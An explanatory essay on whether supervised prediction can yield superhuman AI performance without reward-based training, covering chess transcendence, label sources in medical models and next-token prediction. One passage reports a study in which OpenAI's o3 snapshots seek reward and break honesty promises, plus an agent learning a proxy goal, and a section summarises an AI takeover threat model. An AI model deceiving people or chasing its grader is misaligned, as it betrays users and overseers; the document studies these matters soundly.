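# Superhuman performance from supervised prediction without outcome-directed reinforcement learning

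## The question and the terms it is asked in

In supervised prediction, engineers collect inputs with known answers and adjust an artificial intelligence system until its own answers come close to the known ones. Systems trained this way now predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather and play chess, and some do better than the people or older methods researchers have compared them with. By the usual account, they did so without outcome-directed reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score for the result and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised the score. Researchers disagree about how much supervised prediction could achieve.

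The imitation ceiling is the claim that a model trained to copy humans cannot do better than the humans it copies. Such a model's only objective is to match what people produced, so one might expect it to equal an expert at best, as *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes. Specialists take the claim seriously. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), says that designers do not generally intend an imitator to outperform its expert, and that the exceptions add some further mechanism. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the same first impression to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 but disputed it. He argued that a good enough network could work out how a person of great insight would behave even if no such person exists.

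Yet Zhang and colleagues trained chess models that sometimes outplayed everyone whose games they were trained on. For proteins and weather, the ceiling may not apply at all, because the recorded answers come from laboratory measurements and the weather that followed rather than from human judgment.

### One chess model, trained in two ways

A model can be trained on a file of chess games between amateurs. Each position is an input, and the move the player made there is its label, the answer the model is trained to match. The model gives a probability for every possible move. In one position, it might give 60% to a knight move, 30% to the pawn push that the amateur played, and 10% to everything else. The loss measures how far the prediction missed. For probabilities, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The training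 program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the pawn push more likely (at 50% the loss would be 0.69), then goes on to the next position.

Barto and Dietterich give the general form of supervised learning in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*. Inputs x come from a fixed distribution D(x), and each has a label y. The learner picks a function h that minimizes the average loss L(y, h(x)) over D, and in practice it estimates that average from the training examples. For the chess model, this means that common positions count for more than rare ones. The labels can also be wrong, since the definition allows a noisy source such as a human judge who makes occasional errors.

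When the labels are the actions or words of a demonstrator, supervised prediction is also imitation learning. The demonstrator can be an algorithm as well as a person, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count both as experts. The loss does not depend on outcomes, such as who won a chess game. If the demonstrator pushed a pawn and lost a queen as a result, making that move more likely still lowers the loss, and preferring a winning knight move raises it.

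The same model can instead be trained by outcome-directed reinforcement learning, without a file of correct moves. The model plays games, a program scores each one as a win or a loss, and training raises the probability of the moves that came before wins. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal, where each reading rates the current spot but doesn't show where to go next. They recommend the method for tasks that people can score but few can perform, such as master-level chess. The feedback is much less informative than in supervised prediction, because one result applies to all forty moves of a game, including blunders, and good moves become more probable than bad ones only over many games. The model must also try moves before it has evidence that they are good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this need among the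 reasons reinforcement learning is often harder than supervised learning.

### The test that separates them

The two kinds of training differ in whether the model's behavior changes the data it is scored on. Suppose the chess model comes to give almost no probability to opening with the b-pawn. In supervised training, the dataset still holds as many b-pawn games as before, and the model keeps training on them. In reinforcement learning, the model plays the games it learns from, so b-pawn games almost disappear from its training data.

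*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts the contrast formally. Write D for the distribution of the data, h for a predictor, π for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), s for a played-out episode and R for the reward. The two kinds of training then solve

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(y,h(x))] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_\pi}\,[R(s)].$$

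On the left, D does not depend on h, while on the right the distribution depends on the policy, so changing the policy changes the data. Another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), likewise describes supervised learning as a process in which the engineer collects a large amount of data at the start and the learning system never interacts with the environment again. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* and denied that predicting the next piece of text counts as a goal: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

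Renaming prediction as reinforcement learning doesn't change the result of the test, because the next position in the file is the same whatever the model guessed about the last one. Patel, replying to Sutton, suggested roughly this renaming, in which each guess is an action, a correct guess is a reward, and prediction is reinforcement learning with very short games. Barto and Dietterich agree that prediction can always be converted into reinforcement learning, but they add that this makes the problem harder for no obvious gain and that the reverse conversion is not possible in general.

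Forecasts that can change what they predict are a harder case. *Performative Prediction* (2023) goes back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy. A traffic forecast can likewise prove wrong because drivers avoid the road it marked as busy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, release it, and find that the release has shifted the data. If they retrain on the shifted data, the model has influenced what it is scored on. Within one round, training does not favour a forecast for the effects it would have, but this is less certain over many rounds. Weather and protein structure prediction avoid the problem because the predictions do not affect the storm or the molecule.

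Information about outcomes can also enter through the choice of data. A developer might train the model only on the winners' moves. This is still supervised prediction under the test because the file is fixed, but the selection depends on who won. The labels might also come from a program that learned from rewards. In that case reinforcement learning contributed to the model's ability, even though the model never acted during training. Anyone who claims that reinforcement learning contributed nothing to a system's ability therefore has to apply the test to the sources of its labels as well as to its own training.

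### Search, agency and reward

Search is another possible source of strength, and it can work without any training. A search program generates many candidate moves, plans or designs and keeps those that score best. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's best replies and uses a small neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. If a model trained on amateur games proposed moves for such a program to check, the combination might play far better than the model alone. The model therefore has to be tested with the search switched off to measure what training contributed. This separation is harder in reinforcement learning, which has search built in. Barto and Dietterich describe it as search combined with long-term memory, so that a learner can remember where it found good results and return there directly.

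Agency means choosing actions because of their expected effect on the world, across varied situations, and it comes in degrees. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates this with a thermostat that gains abilities in steps. It controls the heating better, then controls the windows, and eventually buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Useful behaviour does not always need much agency. Grace also imagines a machine made of a huge number of fixed responses, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that reliably tidies a house but would never discover a new way to tidy it. Some authors use the word "agency" more loosely. *AIXIjs* (2017) says that agency enters a learning problem as soon as the training data depend on the system's actions, which is the same as the test above. A system could meet that condition throughout its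 training and still end up with only fixed responses.

The word "reward" is also used loosely, and this causes more confusion. In training, a reward is a number the training program uses to decide which behaviour to make more likely. The trained model need not have it as a goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever was going on in the robot just before, and most of that will have been about trash. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward, and argues that this kind of training will not in general produce one. The argument covers only methods in which the system learns its policy directly from rewards, without a model of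 its environment.

Reward-seeking is a property of the trained system, and there is now some evidence of how it arises. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, trained two copies of each on invented documents with opposite accounts of the grader's preferences, then compared the copies' behavior. With a late snapshot, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained on the opposite account. With an earlier snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%.

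Training with rewards can therefore make a model seek reward, and in this run reward-seeking increased with more training. Turner's claim, however, was about systems that value reward for its own sake. The measurement by Højmark and colleagues does not distinguish those from systems that seek the grader's approval as a means to something else, so it does not refute the claim. Training with rewards can also have other outcomes. The same paper describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was.

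Whether a system pursues goals is a separate question from how it was trained. A chess model trained on wins might choose a move because it predicts that the move will lead to checkmate, a goal within the game that is unrelated to any grader. It might instead rely on a very large stock of good habits. The training method doesn't settle the question for models that never received a reward, either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that training a network to predict text does not mean that it thinks internally about the next word, just as evolution by survival does not mean that animals think about survival all day. The training method is some evidence of what a system pursues, but it can't replace examining the system.

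### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Claims that a system surpasses humans differ a good deal in what they assert. The least demanding one is that the system does better than the people in its data. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence and define it exactly. Let experts f₁ to f_k produce the data, and let R(f) be the average score that f earns on a set of test inputs. A trained model f̂ transcends its experts when

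$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i),$$

that is, when it beats the best single contributor and not merely the average one. One of their chess models saw only games by players rated up to 1000 and played at about 1500. As a fact about learning that is remarkable. As chess it is amateur play, which plenty of people surpass.

Doing better than the best individual is a stricter standard, which a chess program meets when it beats the world champion. The standard is harder to apply when a system's strength is breadth. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that converses with equal competence about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. Perhaps no living person could do the same, but the chatbot might not know more cryptography than a cryptographer.

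But experts usually work with tools, so the comparison may be with experts who have their tools. Grace calls human-level capability a moving target for this reason. An AI system that made pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than an artist in late 2022, who had image-generating software. In weather forecasting, only the comparison with experts using their tools is of much interest, because forecasters have relied on computer simulations of the atmosphere for decades.

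Last, a system might outdo a whole field, including its people, instruments and accumulated results. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat better than any single physicist would contribute noticeably to such a project but would not replace it. Predicting one quantity better than every specialist also falls far short of outdoing a field, because a field's researchers have to decide which quantities are worth predicting and what to do with the answers.

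On some tasks, people already perform at or near the best possible level. Nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than a careful adult, and Grace suspects that chaos in the atmosphere keeps any forecaster, human or machine, from predicting the weather much further ahead than people already do. A small margin over humans can therefore mean either that a method is weak or that the task leaves little room for improvement, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

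### The argument in five premises

Optimism about supervised prediction tends to rest on an argument of the following form.

1. Certain trained systems surpass humans at their tasks.
2. No outcome-directed reinforcement learning produced those systems.
3. So outcome-directed reinforcement learning is not necessary for surpassing humans.
4. What made the difference was data richer than human judgement.
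5. So developers could reach broad superhuman ability in the same way, without reward-seeking agency.

Premise 3 follows from the two before it and needs only one sound example, because a single counterexample, however narrow its task, refutes a claim that something is necessary. To be sound, the example must involve a system that surpasses humans in a stated sense, and the argument must use that sense throughout. A model that beats beginners, for instance, can't later be used as proof that machines beat grandmasters. No stage of the system's development, including the production of its labels, can have used rewards for results. If the system's performance depends partly on search, the claim covers only the performance it reaches without search.

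Premise 4 is a causal claim, so examples of success cannot establish it by themselves. A chess model might surpass its teachers because their individual mistakes cancel out, even if nothing in the data goes beyond human judgement. A larger network or a better design might explain a result that people credit to the data. The best evidence would come from experiments that change only one ingredient.

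The last step is an extrapolation, and it is by far the weakest part of the argument. It moves from tasks with plenty of recorded answers to abilities in general, many of which have no recorded answers. It also moves from how a system learned to what the system will pursue. Someone can accept premise 3 in full and still reject this step. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reported that David Silver and Sutton present agents that learn from their own experience as the path to superhuman intelligence. A protein predictor that never received a reward does not refute them, since rewards could be unnecessary for predicting proteins but still indispensable for running a laboratory.

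Premise 5 matters particularly to AI safety researchers. Early proposals for question-answering or tool-like AI assumed that people could have the useful abilities without the agency. In Grace's outline, the familiar argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival starts from the expectation that such systems will be goal-directed. A system that consistently maximises some goal has a reason to take control of anything that affects that goal. Grace suggests that a system without goals might do nearly the same intellectual work, so long as a person looks at the objective, decides what needs doing and asks the questions. Relying on a person in this way slows the work little when the task is large and slow, as in much of science, but more when the situation changes faster than a person can keep up with. If supervised prediction can reach broad superhuman ability, people can keep this arrangement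 even as the systems become much more capable than they are; otherwise, anyone who wants that ability will have a reason to build agents.

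## What sets the limit for a model trained to predict

Premise 4 is that rich data made the difference. The most a model could learn from a given dataset, if nothing else held it back, is what a perfect learner would learn with unlimited examples and a network large enough to represent any rule. The perfect learner's answers would depend only on the inputs, the labels and the loss. Real models fall short of this limit, often by a lot, but training moves them toward it.

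### What a perfect learner converges to

Suppose thousands of amateurs reach the same chess position. Half of them move a knight, 40% push a pawn, and 10% make a move that loses the queen. A model that predicts exactly these percentages has an average loss of about 0.94. A model that gives 98% to the knight move and 1% to each of the others has an average loss of about 2.31, even if the knight move is the best on the board. Training on these games therefore pushes a model to match how often the amateurs play each move, including the blunder.

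The same holds for any input x. Write p(y|x) for how often each label y really occurs with that input, and q(y|x) for the probability the model gives it. The average loss at x, known as the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log q(y\mid x) \;=\; H(p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the labels are and does not depend on the model. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A perfect learner therefore ends up with q = p, the conditional distribution of the labels.

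When the label is a number, such as a temperature, engineers often use the squared error instead. For a guess a, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-a)^2 \mid x\big] \;=\; \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) \;+\; \big(a-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big)^2,$$

which is smallest when a is the conditional mean, the average label for that input. If the same morning conditions lead to 10 degrees on half of all days and 20 degrees on the other half, the best forecast under this loss is 15 degrees, a temperature that never occurs.

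Neither formula contains a term for human ability. Human limits affect the model only through the labels, and some of the errors in those labels average out. Suppose doctors estimate a quantity from a scan, and each estimate is the sum of the true value t(x), an error b(x) that all doctors share, and individual noise that averages to zero. The conditional mean is then t(x) + b(x), which includes the shared error but not the noise. A model trained only on human judgement could therefore be more accurate than every one of the doctors.

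Something similar can happen with yes-or-no labels. Suppose a lesion is cancerous and 60% of doctors would recognise it. A doctor picked at random would be wrong 40% of the time, but a model that has learned this 60% and always gives the most probable answer would get the lesion right. The gain comes from choosing that answer rather than copying the doctors' mix of answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that only copies a mixture of experts, including their mistakes, cannot beat the best of them.

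The inputs also limit how well a model can predict. If a group of lesions look exactly alike in photographs and 70% of them are malignant, the best possible prediction for each is a 70% chance of malignancy. A bigger network or more photographs of the same kind won't improve that prediction, but a sharper camera or the patient's history might. The limit therefore depends on what produced the labels and on how much information the inputs contain about them.

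### Where labels come from

When people supply the labels, a perfect learner converges to the answers people would give, so their shared mistakes limit its performance. Labels that come from measurements of nature, such as a laboratory result or a record of what happened the next day, remove that limit. The model can then learn patterns that no person has noticed, provided the input contains them. An optimising program can also write the labels, as when a chess engine rates positions for a network to learn from. The limit is then the program's strength, which may be far above any human's, but premise 2 fails if that strength came from rewards.

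Some labels combine measurement with human judgment. A biopsy is a measurement, but a pathologist has to interpret it. The pathologist, who can examine the tissue itself, has better evidence than a dermatologist looking at a photograph. Labels from people can therefore train a model to outperform other people, as long as the labellers have better evidence than the model and the people it is compared with.

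Some outcomes can't be recorded because they never occur. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. Expert guesses can fill the gap, but *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns against treating them as true outcomes. The right answer may be impossible to observe, so disagreement between experts might not be noise around it. The paper also cites earlier work in which different reasonable ways of handling such patients in the data produced materially different models that did about equally well on patients with known outcomes. A dataset of outcomes can therefore contain much human judgement, concentrated in the cases where doctors had to make a choice.

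### The same skin lesions, labelled twice

Training the same network twice on the same inputs, with only the labels changed, shows how much the source of the labels matters. Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, did this with 804 close-up photographs of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. Every lesion had a biopsy result. The researchers also sent the photographs to dermatologists at nine German university hospitals, got about 21 opinions on each, and used the majority vote as a second label. They trained one set of networks on the votes and another on the biopsies, then tested both on 384 of the photographs, always keeping the test photographs out of training.

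The results below treat the biopsy result as the correct diagnosis. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas detected, and specificity is the share of harmless moles correctly identified as harmless.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority vote | 71.8% | 58.7% | 65.1% |
| Network trained on the votes | 69.7% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| Network trained on biopsies | 76.0% | 71.9% | 73.8% |

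The network trained on votes was almost exactly as accurate as the dermatologists who cast them. A vote among 21 people removes most individual mistakes, so the labels contained mainly the errors that dermatologists share, and the network learned those too. The network trained on biopsies used the same photographs and the same design, and it beat the vote by almost nine points. But each network was better than the other at predicting the kind of label it was trained on. When the test labels were the dermatologists' votes, the network trained on biopsies matched only 64.5% of them, against 75.0% for the network trained on votes.

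This is good evidence for premise 4 within one task, because only the labels changed. The comparison with dermatologists is weaker. Junior dermatologists filled in 92 of the 144 questionnaires, and all participants worked from a photograph without seeing the patient. Every lesion had also gone to biopsy, so the set was probably harder than ordinary clinical work, as Hekler and colleagues note. They used a single network design and few images. The biopsy-trained network outperformed dermatologists at reading difficult photographs, which is a narrower task than diagnosing skin cancer.

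A recent study of heart attacks has far more data but a less clean comparison. When a clot blocks a coronary artery, doctors need to know within minutes. They usually check an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to see whether a stretch called the ST segment is raised, but many blockages don't raise it. In *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ECGs from a dataset of 540,372 recordings made in Swedish emergency departments. Only 1,583 of these came from patients with an acute blockage, each labeled by the doctor who had found the blockage by putting a wire into the artery. On new patients, the model gave a randomly chosen blockage a higher score than a randomly chosen other case at least 95% of the time.

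Gustafsson and colleagues then tested their model on *CODE-II* (2025), a Brazilian ECG collection annotated with 66 expert-defined diagnostic classes. The model detected heart attacks with a raised ST segment better than a model trained on the Brazilian data, even though the test labels were human diagnoses. They concluded that a model trained on human labels can reach "the best conceivable human level", while one trained on outcomes can exceed it.

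Their conclusion may be right, but this result is weak support for it. On a test made of human labels, a model that had learned those labels perfectly would do as well as any model with the same inputs could. If another model beat the one trained in Brazil, the Brazilian model had not reached its limit. It may have fallen short because only 2,735 of the roughly two million Brazilian exams used carried the relevant label, and some labels seem to have been wrong. A cardiologist who knew the Swedish model's predictions reviewed ten of its confident false alarms and found the classic heart-attack pattern in eight. The cardiologist also found a clear pattern in five of the ten cases the model had confidently missed. The comparison suggests that outcomes can be better training labels than human diagnoses even when the aim is to match human diagnoses, though the two models also learned from different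 patients in different countries.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes a direct comparison with clinicians. Al-Zaiti and colleagues developed ECG models on 4,026 patients with chest pain and judged them against outcomes confirmed by angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the model scored 0.91 at spotting blockages, clinicians 0.79 and commercial software 0.78. The model's lead over clinicians was smaller among 3,287 patients at two other sites, where it scored 0.87 and they scored 0.80.

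Many studies could not detect such a lead even if it existed. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference answer was someone's reading of the same image the model was given, or the reviewers could not establish what it was. A high score against a reading of the same X-ray means that the model agrees with clinicians. If the X-ray misled them, a correct answer would lower the model's score.

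### Text, where the sources mix

Text doesn't fit into just one of these groups. People choose the words, but many words record things that no person decided. A scientist types the figure in the results section of a paper, but an experiment determined it. A language model learns by predicting each piece of text from the text before it, so the source of the label can change several times within a sentence.

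Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, used this fact to argue against the imitation ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models trained to predict text. Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty of this task isn't limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who ever wrote online. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer multiplied 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model predicting the page from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict 89. With large enough primes, the list is still quick to write, but no known method lets an ordinary computer predict it in a practical amount of time. Hashes are scrambled strings that are easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it, so a page that lists hashes before their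 original texts is also much harder to predict than to write.

The less exotic examples matter more. To predict a news story, a model may have to predict an event that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict as it goes along. Making a mistake takes no special insight, but predicting which mistake a person is about to make takes a great deal. An actress with that insight could play the person, errors included, without being as error-prone herself.

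This argument answers the imitation ceiling, because the loss can keep falling after a model has become better than any writer at predicting what comes next. Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that. They object to the post's further claims that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human" and that it would be surprising if models trained on it ended up thinking as humans do.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that one can infer little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. His example is a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive. Christiano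 thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than matching human performance at the things humans do.

Christiano also asked how much of a model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps that people wrote down, which the loss alone cannot settle. One can ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps in human text. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, since models also have a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. Where a model's reasoning does depend on copied steps, human text provides those steps as well as a test for the model to pass.

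Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected to the comparison itself. He argued that human brains also work partly by minimising prediction error, in their case error in predicting sensory input, and that with unlimited resources this task is about as general and as hard as predicting the internet. A physicist looking for the Higgs boson is, among other things, predicting the readings of a detector. On this view, people and language models differ in the data they receive, how they are built and how much computation they can use. A model with limited resources would not use them to guess somebody's random slips. The most efficient way to predict systematic errors may well be to imitate the process that causes them, which would make the model more human-like.

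Yudkowsky replied that *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* claimed only that being an actual human is not enough to solve the task GPTs train on. That claim is true, and it is sufficient for the argument against the ceiling. A later reviewer made a related complaint about the post's title, writing that the post gives reasons to believe the training task is prediction but hardly addresses what the trained model is. Turner makes the same kind of point about reward.

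The critics have the stronger case on how widely the argument applies. Training weights each string of text by how often it occurs. Lists of large primes are rare, so they count for little, and a model that is halfway to breaking a hash predicts the answer hardly any better than one that has not started. Training does create pressure to exceed human ability, but the pressure is strongest where a small improvement makes prediction better across a great many pages, and such improvements may have little to do with deep reasoning.

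### People against models at guessing the next word

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token (a word or piece of a word) in random passages of web text, showing them the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller, still beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

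Part of the gap may have come from the format. Models receive text cut into tokens, and the cuts can look strange to a person. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the players had struggled with the cuts or because the restriction had removed other things the models were good at predicting, such as rare names.

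Guessing a single token is also not quite what a language model trains to do, since its loss depends on the probability it gives to the right one. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every word of a text, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game with 54 people. Each round showed a passage and two candidate tokens, x and y, one from the original text and the other from a small language model. The player chose a probability that x was the original. A clever player might have tried to spot the machine's token instead of judging which was likelier in the passage, so the researchers weighted the score to remove the advantage. If h(x) and h(y) are the probabilities the player would privately give the two tokens as continuations, the highest expected score comes from answering

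$$p^* = \frac{h(x)}{h(x)+h(y)}.$$

The score was a logarithm of the stated probability, so players could expect to score best by giving their honest estimates, for the same reason that a network trained on cross-entropy converges to the true frequencies. From 1,640 such answers, the researchers estimated the players' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a predictor is in effect choosing between. The players did worse than even GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This second result is less certain than the first because it depends on just 120 passages and on people's skill at stating odds, which is poor, and because some players found the scoring hard to understand.

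These models are old and tiny by current standards, and the gap has grown since. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the gap mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. A model is therefore much more likely than most readers to predict "Tupelo" at the end of a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace. It can also use all of the earlier text when predicting the next word. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one, but human readers do not.

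Oh and Linzen also have evidence that the strongest language models predict less like people than some earlier models did. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts as readers do should account for their reading times. As language models got better at prediction, they at first explained reading times better too. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, and the strongest predictors now fit human reading times worse. Readers have trouble with "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, but models show only mild difficulty, possibly because they can keep several interpretations open at once.

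This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that models trained to predict text would not work the way people do. It also supports the critics, because the measured advantage looks like knowledge and recall. None of these experiments shows a model working out something that the people who wrote the text could not have worked out.

A model can therefore predict text far better than people and still write or reason worse than they do. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that this was already true of GPT-2. A predictor must assign probabilities to all the plausible continuations, while a writer needs only one good one. The predictor also spends part of its capacity on details that don't affect whether a reader finds the text coherent. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can be superhuman at guessing the next token and still plan poorly, and that its high scores may reflect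 broader general knowledge than people have.

A model's answers also depend on whose text it is continuing. Suppose that nine out of ten replies to a medical question on a web forum repeat the same mistake. A perfect predictor of that forum would give the mistake a probability of 90%, and would make it every time if it always chose the most probable answer. The same model might answer correctly if the question appeared in a textbook, because it had to learn to predict textbooks as well as forums. It can therefore have learned more than anyone on the forum knows and still give the forum's answer. When nobody has yet answered a question in writing, the model can be right only if something it learned from other text applies.

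## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Always giving the most probable answer makes a model repeat a forum's most common mistakes, but it can also make the model better than everyone it learned from. Chess is a good place to measure this because a rating shows how well the trained model plays. If a model trained only on amateurs' moves beats all of those amateurs, its advantage can't come from labels that contain more information than human judgement.

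### Why copying alone is not enough

To prove that pure copying cannot beat the best expert, Zhang and colleagues start with an idealised case. For each position in a dataset, a player drawn at random from a group of k supplies the move. A reward function, which the model never sees, scores every possible move. A perfect learner then reproduces the average of the players' move probabilities:

$$\hat f(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).$$

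Scores average in the same way, because a model that makes a move 30% of the time gets 30% of that move's score from it. Therefore

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

If three players average 40, 50 and 60 points, a model that copies them averages 50. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in every position, and specialists who mostly play the positions they understand would break that assumption.

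### How a lower temperature works as a vote

The program that picks a move from a chess model's probabilities can favour the most probable moves. Engineers control this with a number called the temperature, τ. In the usual rule, each probability p becomes

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the move probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares them and rescales them to sum to 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the program gets closer to always playing the most probable move. This adjustment uses no information about who won.

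Suppose a player with ten legal moves picks one at random 60% of the time and plays the best one otherwise. The player then chooses the best move with probability 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 and each of the other nine with probability 0.06. A model that copies these probabilities exactly also plays the best move 46% of the time. Sampling from the model at temperature 0.5 raises this to about 87%, and always taking its most probable move raises it to 100%. This works because the player's mistakes, which make up more than half of all moves, are spread over nine options, so each is much less common than the best move.

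If 55% of players instead make the same tempting blunder while the rest play as before, the blunder has a probability of about 0.58 and the best move about 0.21.

| Chance of playing the best move | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Top move only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes scattered at random | 46% | 87% | 100% |
| 55% of players share one blunder | 21% | 11% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature now makes the model play worse, and as the temperature approaches zero, it blunders every time. The remaining players split their moves among ten options, so the blunder becomes the most common move once about 29% of players share it.

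Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always playing the model's top move does. They give two cases where this is certain to happen. In the first, a single expert plays the best move except for random slips, as in the first row of the table. The votes then come from the same person on different occasions. In the second, each expert plays perfectly in some positions and at random in the rest. At least one expert knows the best move in every position, and the others' guesses are spread evenly across the moves. With unlimited data, even a tiny lead for the best move is enough. If one player in a thousand knows the best of ten moves and the rest choose at random, that move gets a probability of 10.09%, against 9.99% for each of the others. A real model would need an enormous number of examples to learn such a small difference.

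Training on several players' games can also produce a model that finds the best move when training on any one player's games would not. Suppose two players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the first player makes one particular blunder and the second makes a different one. At a low enough temperature, a model trained on either player's games alone would almost always blunder. In the combined data, the best move has 40% and each blunder has 30%, so a model trained on both players' games would almost always play the best move.

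### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with ChessFormer, a set of 50-million-parameter networks of the same general type as most language models. The training games came from Lichess, a free chess site that recorded about a billion games between January and October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each game was a string of text that listed the moves and ended with the result, and the models learned to predict it character by character. They were given neither a board nor the rules. They predicted the result like the rest of the text, and training gave no extra weight to the winner's moves.

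To rate the ChessFormer models, Zhang and colleagues first had the engine Stockfish, at its levels 1, 3 and 5, play several hundred games on Lichess against bots that imitate human players. These games gave the three levels ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, though the paper later gives a rating nearer 1450 for the first. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, so the first model would beat even the strongest players in its data most of the time. The ratings are based entirely on games against one engine, Stockfish, and people might find weaknesses that those games didn't reveal. But the uncertainty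 in Stockfish's own ratings was around 50 points, far too little to explain a gap of more than 400.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at the lowest temperature against Stockfish level 1. For each move, they sampled 100 moves that the same model might have played at temperature 1, and used Stockfish to compare the chances of winning. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. In one of their illustrations, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and only one move avoids a heavy loss. The probability that the model plays that move rises as the temperature falls. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%, so the model was still far from playing well, but it made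 fewer of the blunders that lose games between weak players.

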